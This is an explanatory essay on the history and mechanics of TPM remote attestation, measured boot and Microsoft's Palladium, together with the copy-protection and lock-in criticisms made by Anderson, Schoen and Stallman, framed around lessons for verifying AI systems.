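# Trusted computing and TPM attestation: what their history teaches AI verification

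## How a computer proves what software it is running

Trusted computing is an industry programme, begun in 1999, to give computers hardware that keeps a protected record of which software they run and reports it. Its best-known product is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent processor firmware that stores cryptographic keys and signs reports about its machine. In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed report to a distant party, the verifier, as evidence of the software it has loaded, and the verifier decides whether to accept it.

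The verifier wants to know what a machine outside its control is running. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004), a paper from IBM's research laboratory, gives as examples a customer who wants to be sure that nobody has tampered with a banking website and a company that wants to check whether its outsourcing partner runs the promised software. Today the machine may be an AI company's server, and the verifier may be a government, a rival company or a customer who sends the server private data. In each case the owner possesses and administers the machine, and may have reasons to mislead the verifier.

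Evidence of what software a computer is running has to come from a part of the machine that its software cannot rewrite. An altered program can return a false answer when queried, and so can an altered operating system or firmware beneath it.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 1999 | Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft form the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance |
| January 2001 | The alliance publishes version 1.0 of its specification |
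| 2002 | IBM builds hardware based on the specification into its ThinkPad T30 laptop |
| 2003 | The Trusted Computing Group succeeds the alliance |
| April 2014 | The group announces TPM 2.0 |
| October 2021 | Microsoft releases Windows 11, which requires a TPM 2.0 |

More than a billion devices include the Trusted Computing Group's technologies, according to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). The hardware spread much further than the practice of attesting ordinary PCs to outsiders.

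### Measuring each stage before it runs

In trusted computing, a measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before it runs. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number (160 bits with SHA-1, which early TPMs used). Changing a single byte of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches a given hash, so the hash identifies the file.

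A PC starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In the procedure Osborn and Challener (2013) describe, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash in the TPM before running it. The order matters because a malicious bootloader can do a great deal once it has control, so the firmware must record its hash first.

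The first code to run in the chain has nothing before it that could measure it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls such components roots of trust and states that their misbehaviour cannot be detected. The verifier therefore relies on certificates in which a manufacturer or an evaluator vouches for the component's design.

The record itself sits in the TPM's Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register:

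new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

The TPM appends each new measurement to the register's current contents, hashes the whole and stores the result in the register. A reboot resets the register to zero, so after three measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃ it holds H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. This number depends on all three measurements and their order. It stays the same size however many measurements follow, which matters on a chip with very little memory.

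As a toy example, suppose H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, squares the result and keeps the last three digits. The firmware's measurement is 112, the bootloader's is 205 and the kernel's is 331.

| What the machine loads, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware, bootloader, kernel | 544 | 169 | 196 |
| Firmware, altered bootloader (618), kernel | 544 | 476 | 569 |
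| Firmware, kernel, bootloader | 544 | 321 | 304 |

An attacker who has installed the altered bootloader wants to change the register from 569 to 196, the value that a verifier expects. Without rebooting, the attacker can only extend the register. With the toy function, extending it with 31 works, because 7 × 569 + 31 = 4014, and 4014² ends in 196. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this. Finding a value that works for SHA-1 would take on the order of 2¹⁶⁰ guesses, and TPM 2.0 also supports stronger functions. Rebooting clears the register, but it also returns control to the first code in the chain, and the measuring begins again.

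Some processors can start a second chain of measurements without a reboot. In this *dynamic* launch, the processor itself measures a chosen piece of code and protects the memory that holds it. The new measurements go into separate registers, so the record of the ordinary boot is unchanged.

### The challenge and the quote

A remote verifier cannot trust a register value alone, because the computer's owner could send the expected value whatever software is running. The verifier also needs a signature that only the TPM can make, and a way to know that the signature is recent.

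Sailer and colleagues built the whole exchange for Linux. The industry specifications of the time covered a machine only up to its bootloader. The IBM group changed the kernel so that it also measured programs, shared libraries and kernel modules as it loaded them, without the new processor mode that Microsoft's Palladium design required. A running system loads these files in no fixed order, so no verifier could predict the final register value. The kernel therefore also keeps an event log, an ordered list of the individual measurements (about 500 entries on one author's workstation), and the register serves to protect that list. The exchange runs as follows:

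1. The verifier generates an unpredictable 160-bit random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The machine loads its attestation key into the TPM. Outside the TPM this private key exists only in encrypted form.
3. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. This signed statement is the quote.
4. The machine sends the quote and the event log to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the certificate of the attestation key, then the signature, then the nonce. Finally it replays the log: starting from zero, it extends a simulated register with each entry in turn and compares the result with the quoted value.

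The nonce check catches an owner who reuses an old quote, made before the machine was compromised. The certificate check catches one who borrows a clean machine's quote, provided that the certificate ties the key to a known machine. If anyone deletes or edits a log entry, the replayed log no longer matches the quote, so the log can be stored in unprotected memory.

Once the verifier has a valid log, it compares the hashes in it with reference values, which are the hashes it accepts as belonging to good software. It also needs a policy for entries that match none of them. To test this, the IBM group attacked one of their own machines with lrk5, a Linux rootkit (a set of modified system programs that hide an intruder). Before the attack, entry 110 of the log was the system's logging program. Afterwards, entry 110 was still there and entry 525 recorded a program of the same name with a different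 hash, because the rootkit had replaced the file on disk but could not alter the record.

Measuring files added little delay. Extending the register took about 5 milliseconds, but the kernel kept a record of the files it had already measured and had not seen change, so it could skip rehashing in more than 99.9% of cases. When the kernel could not guarantee a correct measurement, for instance because someone opened a measured script for writing while another program was using it, it extended the register with a random number and discarded the number. After that, no log could match the register until the next reboot.

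A quote covers only the time from the last boot to the moment the quote is made. Sailer and colleagues describe a customer who challenges a web server before and after a purchase and gets a clean answer both times. An intruder could have taken over the server just after the first answer, handled the purchase and rebooted the machine into its clean state before the second. The paper's remedy is a counter in the TPM that can only increase. If the machine enters a new count in the log at every boot, the verifier can detect a reboot between the two answers by checking whether the second log begins with the whole of the first.

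Other gaps are harder to fix. The IBM design does not cover attacks in which a device overwrites kernel memory directly. It also leaves out physical attacks on the hardware, a serious omission when the suspected party owns the machine and keeps it in its own building. *Attestation Security*, from the present-day attestation service Keylime, adds that nothing in the TPM ensures that log entries are true. The TPM certifies only that it received a certain sequence of hashes. Any program on the machine can append further entries, though none can remove one. The evidence is therefore only as good as the code that took the measurements, so a verifier has to check the entries for the firmware, bootloader and kernel before it gives any weight to what that kernel recorded.

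### Keys and sealed secrets

A quote depends on two kinds of key. The endorsement key is unique to one TPM and identifies it, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. The attestation key signs the quotes. Keeping the two separate protects privacy. If a machine signed everything with its endorsement key, every verifier could recognise it by that key. Instead, a third party can certify that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM without revealing which one.

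The owner could also try to forge a quote by writing a false one as an ordinary file and asking the TPM to sign it with the attestation key. To prevent this, the Trusted Computing Group has the TPM start every report it generates about itself with the same special value, and the TPM will not sign outside data that starts with that value using an attestation key.

A genuine TPM may still be in the wrong machine. According to Keylime, the certificate for a TPM's endorsement key contains no information about the computer it is in. The specification therefore defines a separate platform certificate, in which the computer's maker vouches for the physical link between the two. The signatures are also due for replacement. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, one for endorsement keys and another for attestation keys.

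The TPM can also use the same registers locally to seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only while chosen registers hold specified values. BitLocker, the disk encryption feature in Windows, can protect a disk's key this way. If a thief starts the laptop with a different bootloader, the register values differ and the disk stays locked. A legitimate update to the measured software also changes the values, so the system has to seal the secret again for each such update.

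### Refusing bad software or recording it

With secure boot, each stage checks the next one's signature and refuses to run it if the check fails. The machine stops, and no outsider receives any evidence. Measured boot instead lets everything run and records it, so that whoever reads the record can judge what ran. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) makes it a principle that a machine may enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it cannot misreport the states it has been in.

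Sailer and colleagues preferred recording because different verifiers have different requirements for the same machine, and letting remote parties decide what it may boot would give them an easy way to shut it down. The two methods also work well together. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes PCs that use secure boot against rootkits and also send their TPM-protected boot measurements to a remote service.

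Recording which software a computer boots addresses a known weakness of refusing to boot software without a valid signature. An attacker can replace a bootloader with an older version that has a security hole but is still validly signed. According to Keylime, such attacks have succeeded and proved difficult to remedy, because revoking the signing key would stop many machines from starting. A verifier that reads the measurements can remove the old bootloader's hash from its reference values without stopping any machine from starting.

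### Who does what

The vocabulary has since settled. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties to an attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, which is an informational document, not an internet standard. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, and the *verifier* appraises that evidence. An *endorser*, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly. A *reference value provider*, usually the maker of the software, supplies the hashes to compare against. A *relying party* acts on the verifier's result. One body may be both verifier and relying party, as when a bank's server checks another system and then refuses to deal with it.

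Much of the work of attestation happens away from the machine. Somebody has to produce reference values for every acceptable version of every measured component and keep them current. In 2007 the Trusted Computing Group expected component makers to measure these values at the factory and publish them in signed documents, for software as well as for video adapters, disk controllers, keyboards and mice.

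### What a trusted execution environment adds

A TPM records what a machine loads but does not stop the rest of the machine from reading or altering it afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides that protection by isolating an area of the processor in hardware, so that the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot read its contents. A TEE also leaves the verifier less to check. Sailer and colleagues had to measure every process on their Linux machine because any process might interfere with any other, while the verifier of a TEE can concentrate on the code inside it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the main forms. Intel's SGX measures a single protected program as it loads. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*, and measure its initial memory at launch.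 The Linux kernel inside that virtual machine then uses the IBM method to measure whatever loads later, logging each file and extending a register either in a virtual TPM or in TDX itself. According to Keylime, many cloud services still require the customer to trust the provider's hypervisor or some other proprietary component, so the isolation is often less complete than the design suggests.

### A hash identifies software and does not judge it

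A matching hash shows the verifier that the machine loaded the same bytes that someone put on a list, but not whether that software is safe, works well or is free of back doors. The Trusted Computing Group's specifications use "trust" to mean an expectation of behaviour, good or bad. The group's example is that people expect a bank to behave like a bank and a thief to behave like a thief.

Sailer and colleagues assume that measuring a program's code is enough to describe its behaviour, but their own example of a server that sells books casts doubt on this. The server's behaviour depends not only on its program files, which have stable hashes, but also on customers' requests and a database of orders, and no verifier could know the right hash of either in advance. A configuration file with the expected hash proves little, because the web server has a command-line option to load a different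 one. The verdict on a program can also change while its file and hash stay the same, because a sensible verifier moves the program from the trusted list to the distrusted one when someone discovers a security hole in it.

Whoever compiles the reference values makes the judgement, and how far a verifier can check that work depends on the software. If the software is open source and builds to identical bytes every time, the verifier can compile it and compute the hash independently. If the software is closed, the verifier receives only a hash from the supplier. It can then confirm, as Imamura writes, that something with that hash is running, but it must trust the supplier for everything else. Similarly, a verifier can establish that a server loaded a proprietary language model's weights file with the announced hash and still know nothing about how the model behaves.

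## The case for trusted computing: the Trusted Computing Group and Microsoft's Palladium

In 2002 an ordinary PC had no safe place to keep a secret from other software on the same machine. Windows could demand a password and control who opened a file, but those controls depended on the kernel, where device drivers from many companies also ran. In *An Overview of Palladium*, a talk at MIT that October, Microsoft software architect LaMacchia gave examples of what a virus could do from there, such as trading a random stock in the owner's name or posting the owner's tax records to a newsgroup. The company at the other end of the connection was also unprotected. *A Trusted Open Platform*, published in July 2003 by England, Lampson and three other Microsoft engineers, pointed out that a bank could not tell a customer's own order from one sent by a subverted program.

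Makers of closed machines, such as game consoles and set-top boxes, had largely avoided the problem by deciding what could run on them, which left a hostile driver no easy way in. England and colleagues thought such machines far too inflexible to replace the PC. They wanted similar protection on a computer that would still run any program and accept any peripheral, without a central authority's permission and at little extra cost. Their design let any program run, but before the hardware released a secret, it identified the program requesting it. IBM's Linux system was likewise designed to identify software rather than forbid it.

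### The chip and the larger plan

The Trusted Computing Group, the consortium behind the TPM, wrote open specifications for hardware building blocks that any computer maker could use. By July 2003, three manufacturers sold chips that followed version 1.1, and IBM shipped PCs with security features based on them, according to a technical FAQ from Microsoft (2003). Windows did not support these chips natively. They also lacked functions that Microsoft needed for its own plan, so the company worked within the group on a new version, TPM 1.2.

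That plan was Palladium, which *Newsweek* first made public in June 2002. Microsoft renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003, though the press largely kept the old name. It required a TPM and changes to the processor, memory controller, USB hardware and graphics chip. Microsoft meant to include it in Longhorn, the version of Windows eventually released as Vista.

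### A second, smaller system beside Windows

A TPM can record that a PC started Windows, but a verifier would learn little from that alone. Windows had tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any driver could expose the rest of the system. England and colleagues doubted that adding sealed keys and attestation could make such a system trustworthy, so their design divided the machine into two parts.

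In Palladium's design, the processor has a second, trusted mode and can mark pages of memory as trusted. Software in the standard mode, including Windows itself, cannot read or write those pages, a restriction called memory curtaining. A small kernel called the nexus runs in this protected memory. It runs small programs called agents and isolates them from one another. The nexus can start while Windows is already running. A verifier can therefore rely on an agent without trusting Windows, most of the drivers or the firmware that started the PC.

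Palladium secures input and output because curtained memory is of limited use if a virus can read keystrokes before the agent receives them or copy the screen afterwards. A trusted USB hub encrypts the keystrokes on their way to the nexus, and a trusted graphics chip protects what the agent displays.

Sealed storage works through two functions:

Seal(secret, program) → encrypted block

Unseal(encrypted block) → secret and the identity of the program that sealed it, or an error

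In the simplest version, a program's identity is its hash. Unseal returns the secret only if the program calling it has the identity named in the block. It also reports which program sealed the secret, because any program may call Seal. Without that report, an attacker could choose an encryption key, seal it for a banking agent and wait for the agent to encrypt a customer's data with it.

In attestation, the hardware signs a message together with the identity of the nexus, and the nexus does the same for its agents. LaMacchia considered attestation the novel part of the design, because the other three features only protect users against malicious code on their own machines.

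The designers foresaw some of the problems with hashes, such as having to reseal secrets after every update. England and colleagues suggested building a public key into the nexus. Each update would come with a signed statement of the new version's hash, and the old nexus would check the signature and reseal its secrets for the new version. This is convenient, but it lets whoever holds the signing key decide which software inherits the secrets.

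They also proposed hashing a program together with its input when the program's behaviour depends on a script or settings file. A verifier could then have told which configuration file a web server had loaded, which IBM's system did not establish. But every combination of program and input would have had its own identity.

### Why programs had to be in two parts

Agents could not use the ordinary Windows programming interface and had a small, separate one instead. The Windows interface had grown for many years and was too complicated to audit for security holes. Using it would also have brought back the dependence on Windows that the partition was supposed to remove.

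A software company that wanted Palladium's protection therefore had to split its program. In a stock-trading program, the charts and menus could stay on the Windows side, but the code that handled the customer's credentials and confirmed each order would have to move into an agent and be rewritten for the smaller interface.

Microsoft promised that everything people ran on Windows would keep running, and the design allowed this. But an old program that ran unchanged remained as vulnerable as before.

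### A protected stock order

Among the uses that England and colleagues describe are a stock-trading program and a confirmation step for online transactions. Put together, they would work like this:

1. The trading program's agent seals the token that authorises trades, so that only this agent can recover it.
2. The user orders ten shares in the ordinary Windows part of the program. The broker sends back a description of the order it has received.
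3. The agent displays the description through the protected graphics chip. If a virus has changed ten shares to ten thousand, the user sees ten thousand.
4. The user approves the order on the protected keyboard, where a virus cannot imitate the keystroke.
5. The agent unseals the token and sends the approval with a signed statement of the agent's identity. The broker checks both before it trades.

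A virus could copy the sealed token but not decrypt it. An infected agent would have a different hash, so it could not unseal the token, and the broker would not recognise the agent. The virus could still block the order, since Windows would still manage most of the PC's devices. The user would also have to be able to tell a protected window from a fake. Peter Biddle, who ran the group building Palladium, said in May 2003 that a protected window needed to look noticeably different from the others, because otherwise malicious software could draw a convincing copy.

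In another scenario, the customer is the verifier and checks the company's computer. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published that month, the Windows architect Bryan Willman described a customer who sends a mailing address to an online shop. The shop's program prints a label and deletes the address. Willman said the customer can be sure that the shop does nothing else with it.

Attestation could not fully support Willman's assurance. Earlier in the interview, he had compared it to the work of a notary, who confirms who signed a document without judging its contents. Microsoft also did not expect to support servers at first, so in the early years most attestation would have involved companies verifying customers' PCs.

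### Attacks on the hardware

The goal, in LaMacchia's words, was to "protect software from software". Microsoft said in its FAQ that the technology was not designed to resist hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine. England and colleagues wrote that this was because tamper resistance costs money and most of the attacks users faced came through software. They expected attackers to break into the hardware of some machines.

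According to the Microsoft FAQ, extracting the keys from one security chip would affect only that machine. This is true of sealed data, but England and colleagues were more careful about attestation, where anyone who extracts a key can impersonate a genuine machine to remote computers. Others can notice and revoke the key if the thief posts it on the internet, but if the thief keeps it secret, detecting the extraction takes something like a physical inspection.

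The designers' case was therefore strongest where an owner wanted protection from malware. They promised much less to a verifier who distrusts the owner.

### Microsoft's replies to its critics

Palladium drew suspicion almost at once. Fisher (2002), in *Palladium Debate Heats Up*, reported growing unease in the security community. Some people saw an attempt to extend the Windows monopoly, while others feared copy protection and a loss of control over their own PCs.

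Microsoft replied in its FAQ that Palladium was opt-in, and that users would decide which nexus could run and which functions that nexus could use. The nexus had no part in starting Windows or loading ordinary programs, so it could not stop Linux or an MP3 player from running. Anyone could write an agent without Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft would publish the source code of the trusted parts for review. Microsoft also wrote that the design rested on the premise that "no policy will be imposed that is not approved by ...", and that it did not intend to police PCs for unlicensed software.

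LaMacchia admitted that each machine's keys were in effect a unique identifier. To protect privacy, Microsoft wanted outside companies to issue pseudonyms for everyday use.

In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published in July, John Manferdelli, the general manager in charge of Palladium, said that Palladium and digital rights management (DRM) did not require each other. DRM is software that enforces a publisher's rules, such as limits on copying, on someone else's computer, and it already existed without Palladium. Manferdelli added that existing DRM systems had to keep their keys in software, and that Palladium would let them use hardware, which is harder to break.

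These replies describe the design accurately, but they are less reassuring about how companies might use it. Microsoft acknowledged in the same FAQ that a company could write a program that would not run without Palladium. It also described DRM as enforcing rules that a user has accepted, even if the machine's owner later tries to subvert them. An owner could decline Palladium, but could not accept a publisher's rules and then overrule them. If a bank or a film service insisted on attestation, an owner who declined Palladium would have to do without the service.

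### Films and the darknet

Palladium began as a way to protect films. Biddle conceived the project in 1997 (about a year later by Manferdelli's account), while looking for ways to protect content on PCs. Butler Lampson, one of the designers, proposed running a small operating system alongside Windows 2000 just to play DVDs. In 1999 he and two colleagues filed patents for a "digital rights management operating system", which he later noted were for NGSCB. An Intel representative quoted in eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan* said that Intel had rejected Microsoft's first approach as too narrow but changed its mind as the idea broadened. By 1999 Biddle's group considered privacy and security the more important uses. Microsoft formally approved the project in October 2001.

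In November 2002 four of the engineers presented a paper arguing that copy protection would fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, began with three assumptions:

- Some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- Users will copy works when they can and when the works interest them.
- Fast connections link the users to one another.

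Together these produce the "darknet", the paper's name for all the ways people pass copies around, from file-sharing networks to discs lent among friends. Once a single unprotected copy of a film gets out, copies spread from person to person, and the protection on everyone else's machine no longer matters.

Microsoft said one of Palladium's strengths was that breaking one chip would not break the others. That helps a film studio little, because Princeton CITP's *DarkNet* (2002) describes the model as "break once, infringe anywhere". Biddle and colleagues added that a protected song is less useful to the buyer than a free copy, so stronger protection may reduce sales, and a seller does better to compete on convenience and price.

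The paper carried a notice that the opinions in it were its authors' and not necessarily Microsoft's. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, later pointed out that Microsoft had never endorsed the paper, and Biddle said he almost lost his job for publishing it.

The engineers' work on Palladium was consistent with their paper. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to mass-market works and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. Someone who breaks into one PC gets only the tax records on that PC. Given their paper, the four probably did not expect Palladium to stop film piracy, but the paper is not evidence of what Microsoft's management expected or what the film studios hoped for.

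### From demonstration to BitLocker

Microsoft first demonstrated Palladium publicly in May 2003 at WinHEC, its conference for hardware makers. The prototype protected data in memory from an attacker and blocked an altered program. It also prevented a remote administration tool from capturing an instant-messaging conversation. Few of the hardware components were available, so Microsoft relied on software emulation. In October it gave developers a preview of the code and announced that the first release would focus on businesses and a later one on consumers.

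At the next WinHEC, in May 2004, Microsoft announced a redesign of Palladium. Customers and independent software companies had told it that they did not want to rewrite their programs to benefit from the system. The new version was meant to protect Windows and its applications more directly, instead of offering a separate environment for new programs. Microsoft also reworked the secure input feature because of its cost, hardware requirements and usability problems. Reports that the company had killed the project appeared immediately, and Microsoft denied them.

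By April 2005, little of the Palladium plan remained in Longhorn, the version of Windows then in development. Longhorn was badly delayed, and Microsoft had already restarted its development once and wanted to ship it in 2006. Microsoft kept a feature called Secure Startup, which became BitLocker.

| Palladium feature | New hardware it needed | What Windows Vista included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory curtaining | Processor and memory controller | Nothing |
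| Secure input and output | USB hub and graphics chip | Nothing |
| Sealed storage | TPM 1.2 | BitLocker's protection of the disk key |
| Attestation | TPM 1.2 | Nothing |

BitLocker's disk encryption did not require software companies to change their programs. It serves the PC's owner and sends no report to anyone else. Microsoft also reused the idea of dividing a machine in two. It said in 2005 that it would build new virtualisation technology on Palladium's foundations, and this became Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. Attestation returned to Windows some years later, mainly so that companies could check the PCs they manage.

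### Why Microsoft gave up most of the plan

The best-supported explanation is the work needed to rewrite programs. Microsoft gave this reason when it announced its decision, and the design made the work necessary. The return on that work also looked poor, because a company that split its program in two could sell the protection only to people with new PCs, and Microsoft itself did not expect adoption in the year of release.

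Hardware was a lesser obstacle. The use of emulators in May 2003 shows that the parts were late, but Intel had announced a supporting line of processors and chipsets in 2002, and Microsoft had prototype hardware to show by November 2003. But cost and hardware requirements contributed to the failure of the first version of secure input.

Vista's delays explain the timing of the 2005 cut and probably why disk encryption survived it, since encryption did not require a redesigned processor or rewritten programs. The delays do not explain the redesign a year earlier.

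The effect of public hostility is harder to judge. Biddle, who was well placed to know, said in 2008 that negative perception had contributed most to the project's end. But he said this years afterwards, and the dates only loosely support him. The outcry began in the summer of 2002, and Microsoft kept to the original design for almost two more years. By 2004 the company was saying that the criticism was fading and that several large corporations were interested, although it had an obvious motive to say so. Hostility could have hurt the project indirectly, by making software companies reluctant to spend money on a platform with Palladium's reputation. But the objection Microsoft reported from those companies was about the work of rewriting their programs. The record best supports the view that this work forced the redesign and that Vista's schedule then eliminated most of what was left, with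 late hardware making both problems worse.

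## The case against: copy protection, lock-in and attestation aimed at the owner

Microsoft and IBM presented trusted computing as protection for a PC's owner against malware. Critics replied that the same hardware could protect a program or a film from the owner. The best known were Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, Seth Schoen of the EFF, and Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. Anderson worried about market power and censorship. Schoen worried about one function, attestation, which he thought the industry could fix, while Stallman rejected the whole purpose of trusted computing.

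### Anderson: power for whoever writes the software

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that the technology would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. In his account, the owner cannot tamper with a protected program or unseal its files with another program, and the software maker sets the program's rules through a server it controls. A film studio could then insist on a player that charges a dollar per viewing.

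Anderson expected documents to matter more than films. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office had to install a rival product, retrain its staff and convert its files. If the firm had received protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need a signed certificate from each client to move them. Few firms would attempt this, so Microsoft could raise its prices. Anderson cited a rule from economics that a software company is worth roughly the total its customers would have to spend to leave. If leaving costs a firm $50,000, the vendor can overcharge it by nearly that much before it leaves.

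European law let companies reverse engineer a competitor's product to make a compatible one. Anderson pointed out that the law did not guarantee they would succeed. Programmers could work out an undocumented file format, but they could not read a strongly encrypted file without the key.

Anderson's censorship argument starts with pirated music. Media players would regularly download a blacklist of songs and refuse to play them. Once such a system existed, he expected the police to get an order against an illegal picture, then a litigant to get one against a libellous document. Eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had written, wherever the copies were.

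Censorship on this scale requires more than lock-in does. Programs must enforce blacklists, companies must maintain those lists, and authorities must be able to give those companies orders. Lock-in requires little more than a popular program and a way to keep its keys from competitors.

### Schoen: the value of not being sure

In *Trusted Computing*, a paper EFF published in October 2003, Schoen objected to attestation but accepted much of the industry's case. He thought curtained memory, secure input and output, and sealed storage would all improve security. He also corrected the common belief that the new PCs would refuse to run existing software.

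Outsiders normally cannot tell what software a PC is running, and Schoen argued that this almost always helps the owner. A company that cannot identify its customers' software cannot make them use a particular program. When Microsoft's MSN website briefly blocked other companies' browsers, users set those browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. The programmers of Samba, a free file server, worked out how Windows machines share files and wrote software that Windows PCs treat as a Windows server. If those PCs had required an attestation before connecting, Microsoft could have shut Samba out.

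Schoen called attestation the linchpin of copy protection. Curtained memory and sealed storage make a restrictive film player harder to tamper with, but they do not stop a customer from downloading the film with an unrestricted player. Attestation lets the studio check the player before sending the film. It can also reveal that the player is running in an emulator, a simulated computer in which the owner could copy the film.

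A year later, Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, argued that attestation could reduce competition even if nobody intended it to. Before a verifier accepts a new platform, somebody has to study its security, which could cost millions of dollars. Verifiers will naturally start with the most popular platforms, so the others will work with fewer services and become even less popular. Samba's programmers had been able to do all the compatibility work themselves. With attestation, they would also have needed cooperation from Microsoft or whoever ran the Windows servers, who had less reason to spend money on compatibility.

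His example was Netrek, an old multiplayer game whose source code anyone could read and change. To prevent cheating, its servers admitted only approved copies of the game program, so a player who changed the code could not join until somebody approved the new version. Netrek's developers wanted people to write their own versions, and they also wanted fair play.

Schoen's 2003 paper also raised a concern that applies to all cryptographic hardware. A manufacturer could secretly build a chip that departs from the published specification and leaks its secrets inside the attestations it signs. The owner would have no obvious way to notice.

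### Stallman: the wrong goal

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because he thought its purpose was to make a computer disobey its owner. Someone who decrypts a document with GPG, a free encryption program, gets an ordinary file to copy or forward, whereas a treacherous program would display the text without producing such a file. In his example, an employee could forward a manager's e-mailed order to shred audit documents to a reporter, but the reporter's computer would not open it.

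Stallman wrote that what supporters said about the benefits was "often correct, just not important". He feared that free operating systems would need a company's authorisation to run at all, and doubted that individual refusals would be enough to stop this.

Stallman has since revised his opinion of the TPM twice. In 2015 he called it "a total failure" as a platform for checking copy protection. He considered its remaining uses, such as detecting secret changes to a computer, innocent, and saw no immediate reason to leave it out of a PC. In 2022 he wrote that TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation, and that the threat he had described in 2002 had become real. The contrast between the two generations of chip is less clear than this suggests, because IBM's Linux system had produced working attestation quotes with an early TPM by 2004. The failure Stallman saw in 2015 must therefore have had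 causes outside the chip.

### What the chip could actually do

David Safford of IBM Research had replied to an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ in October 2002. Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, checked his points on a computer with the chip, running both Windows and Linux. He complained that Anderson had treated the TPM, Palladium and copy protection as one thing, and he listed technical errors:

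- Anderson, in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, version 1.0, had written that the chip "takes charge" when the PC starts and executes each stage in turn. Safford replied that the chip executes nothing and only answers requests.
- Anderson had described a list of approved hardware and a list of revoked serial numbers for pirated software. Neither was in the specifications or in any product.
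- Anderson had written that modified free software would need a certificate from the consortium to use the chip fully. Safford called this "pure invention".
- Anderson had written that the technology would not fix viruses. Safford agreed that it could not prevent badly designed software, but a virus could not steal a private key that never left the chip unencrypted, or unseal a secret on a system it had altered.

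Anderson corrected some of this in version 1.1. He now called the chip a "passive monitoring component" and dropped the claim that nobody could switch off its check for pirated software. He kept the approved list and the revoked serial numbers but said that the nexus, Palladium's small kernel, did the checking. His account still conflicts with Microsoft's, in which anyone could write an agent without Microsoft's approval.

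Safford was right about the chip, but his corrections do not answer Schoen's argument, which depends only on accurate attestation. Safford wrote that most applications did not need to prove anything to a third party. IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to. An outside verifier therefore could not confirm that an IBM chip was genuine, which made coercion through attestation unlikely in 2002. But IBM could have begun recording the keys at any time, and the specifications already provided for it.

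The two sides also disagreed about whether the consortium had designed the chip for copy protection. Safford, who thought copy protection was "stupid", pointed out that the chip could do little to resist an owner with hardware tools and that the consortium's website never mentioned copy protection. Schoen replied that one of the consortium's own white papers had approvingly cited it as a use for the chip.

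Safford's point that the chip is vulnerable to its owner weakens the charge about copy protection for films, but leaves the one about document lock-in largely intact. One skilled person who extracts a film can supply everyone else, as Microsoft's own engineers had argued in their darknet paper. But a company that wants to keep its customers from switching only has to stop most of them, and most will not attack a chip on their motherboard.

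The table separates what the TPM and Palladium would have provided from what somebody else would have had to build.

| What critics feared | What the designs provided | What somebody would have had to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The PC refuses to start unapproved software | Nothing: the TPM records software and cannot block it | A separate blocking mechanism |
| A website turns away unapproved browsers | Attestation | A list of approved browsers and certificates for the TPMs |
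| A studio sends films only to restrictive players | Attestation, sealed storage, curtained memory and secure output | The player and the studio's server |
| A word processor locks its documents against rivals | Sealed storage and attestation | The maker's decision to lock them, and a way to share keys |
| An authority deletes documents on other people's PCs | Protection of the deleting program against the owner | The deletion function, a blacklist and an order to use them |

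### "You can always decline"

Supporters answered the charge of coercion by saying that the owner could switch the TPM off, or leave it on and refuse a particular request for attestation.

Schoen answered that an owner who refused attestation would lose any service that required it. He thought it "economically unreasonable" to assume that people benefit from a technology merely because they can decline it. Anderson compared such owners to people who used Microsoft Word because everyone sent them Word documents. He predicted that by 2008 the consequences of switching trusted computing off might be intolerable.

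The Trusted Computing Group's own draft guidelines lent some support to this argument. They condemned coercing people into using the TPM, but allowed exceptions where coercion was "completely appropriate". Their example was a bank, which might not stay solvent for long if it did not insist on attestation. Schoen observed that no bank was insisting on attestation at the time, and that banks were not failing as a result. He also expected that almost any company could present coercion as a business necessity, and that its competitors would follow.

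The more services require attestation, the harder it is for an owner to refuse it. On PCs, that pressure had not appeared by the date Anderson gave, because Windows Vista did not include attestation. His reasoning could still hold on devices where attestation is common, such as phones.

### Owner Override

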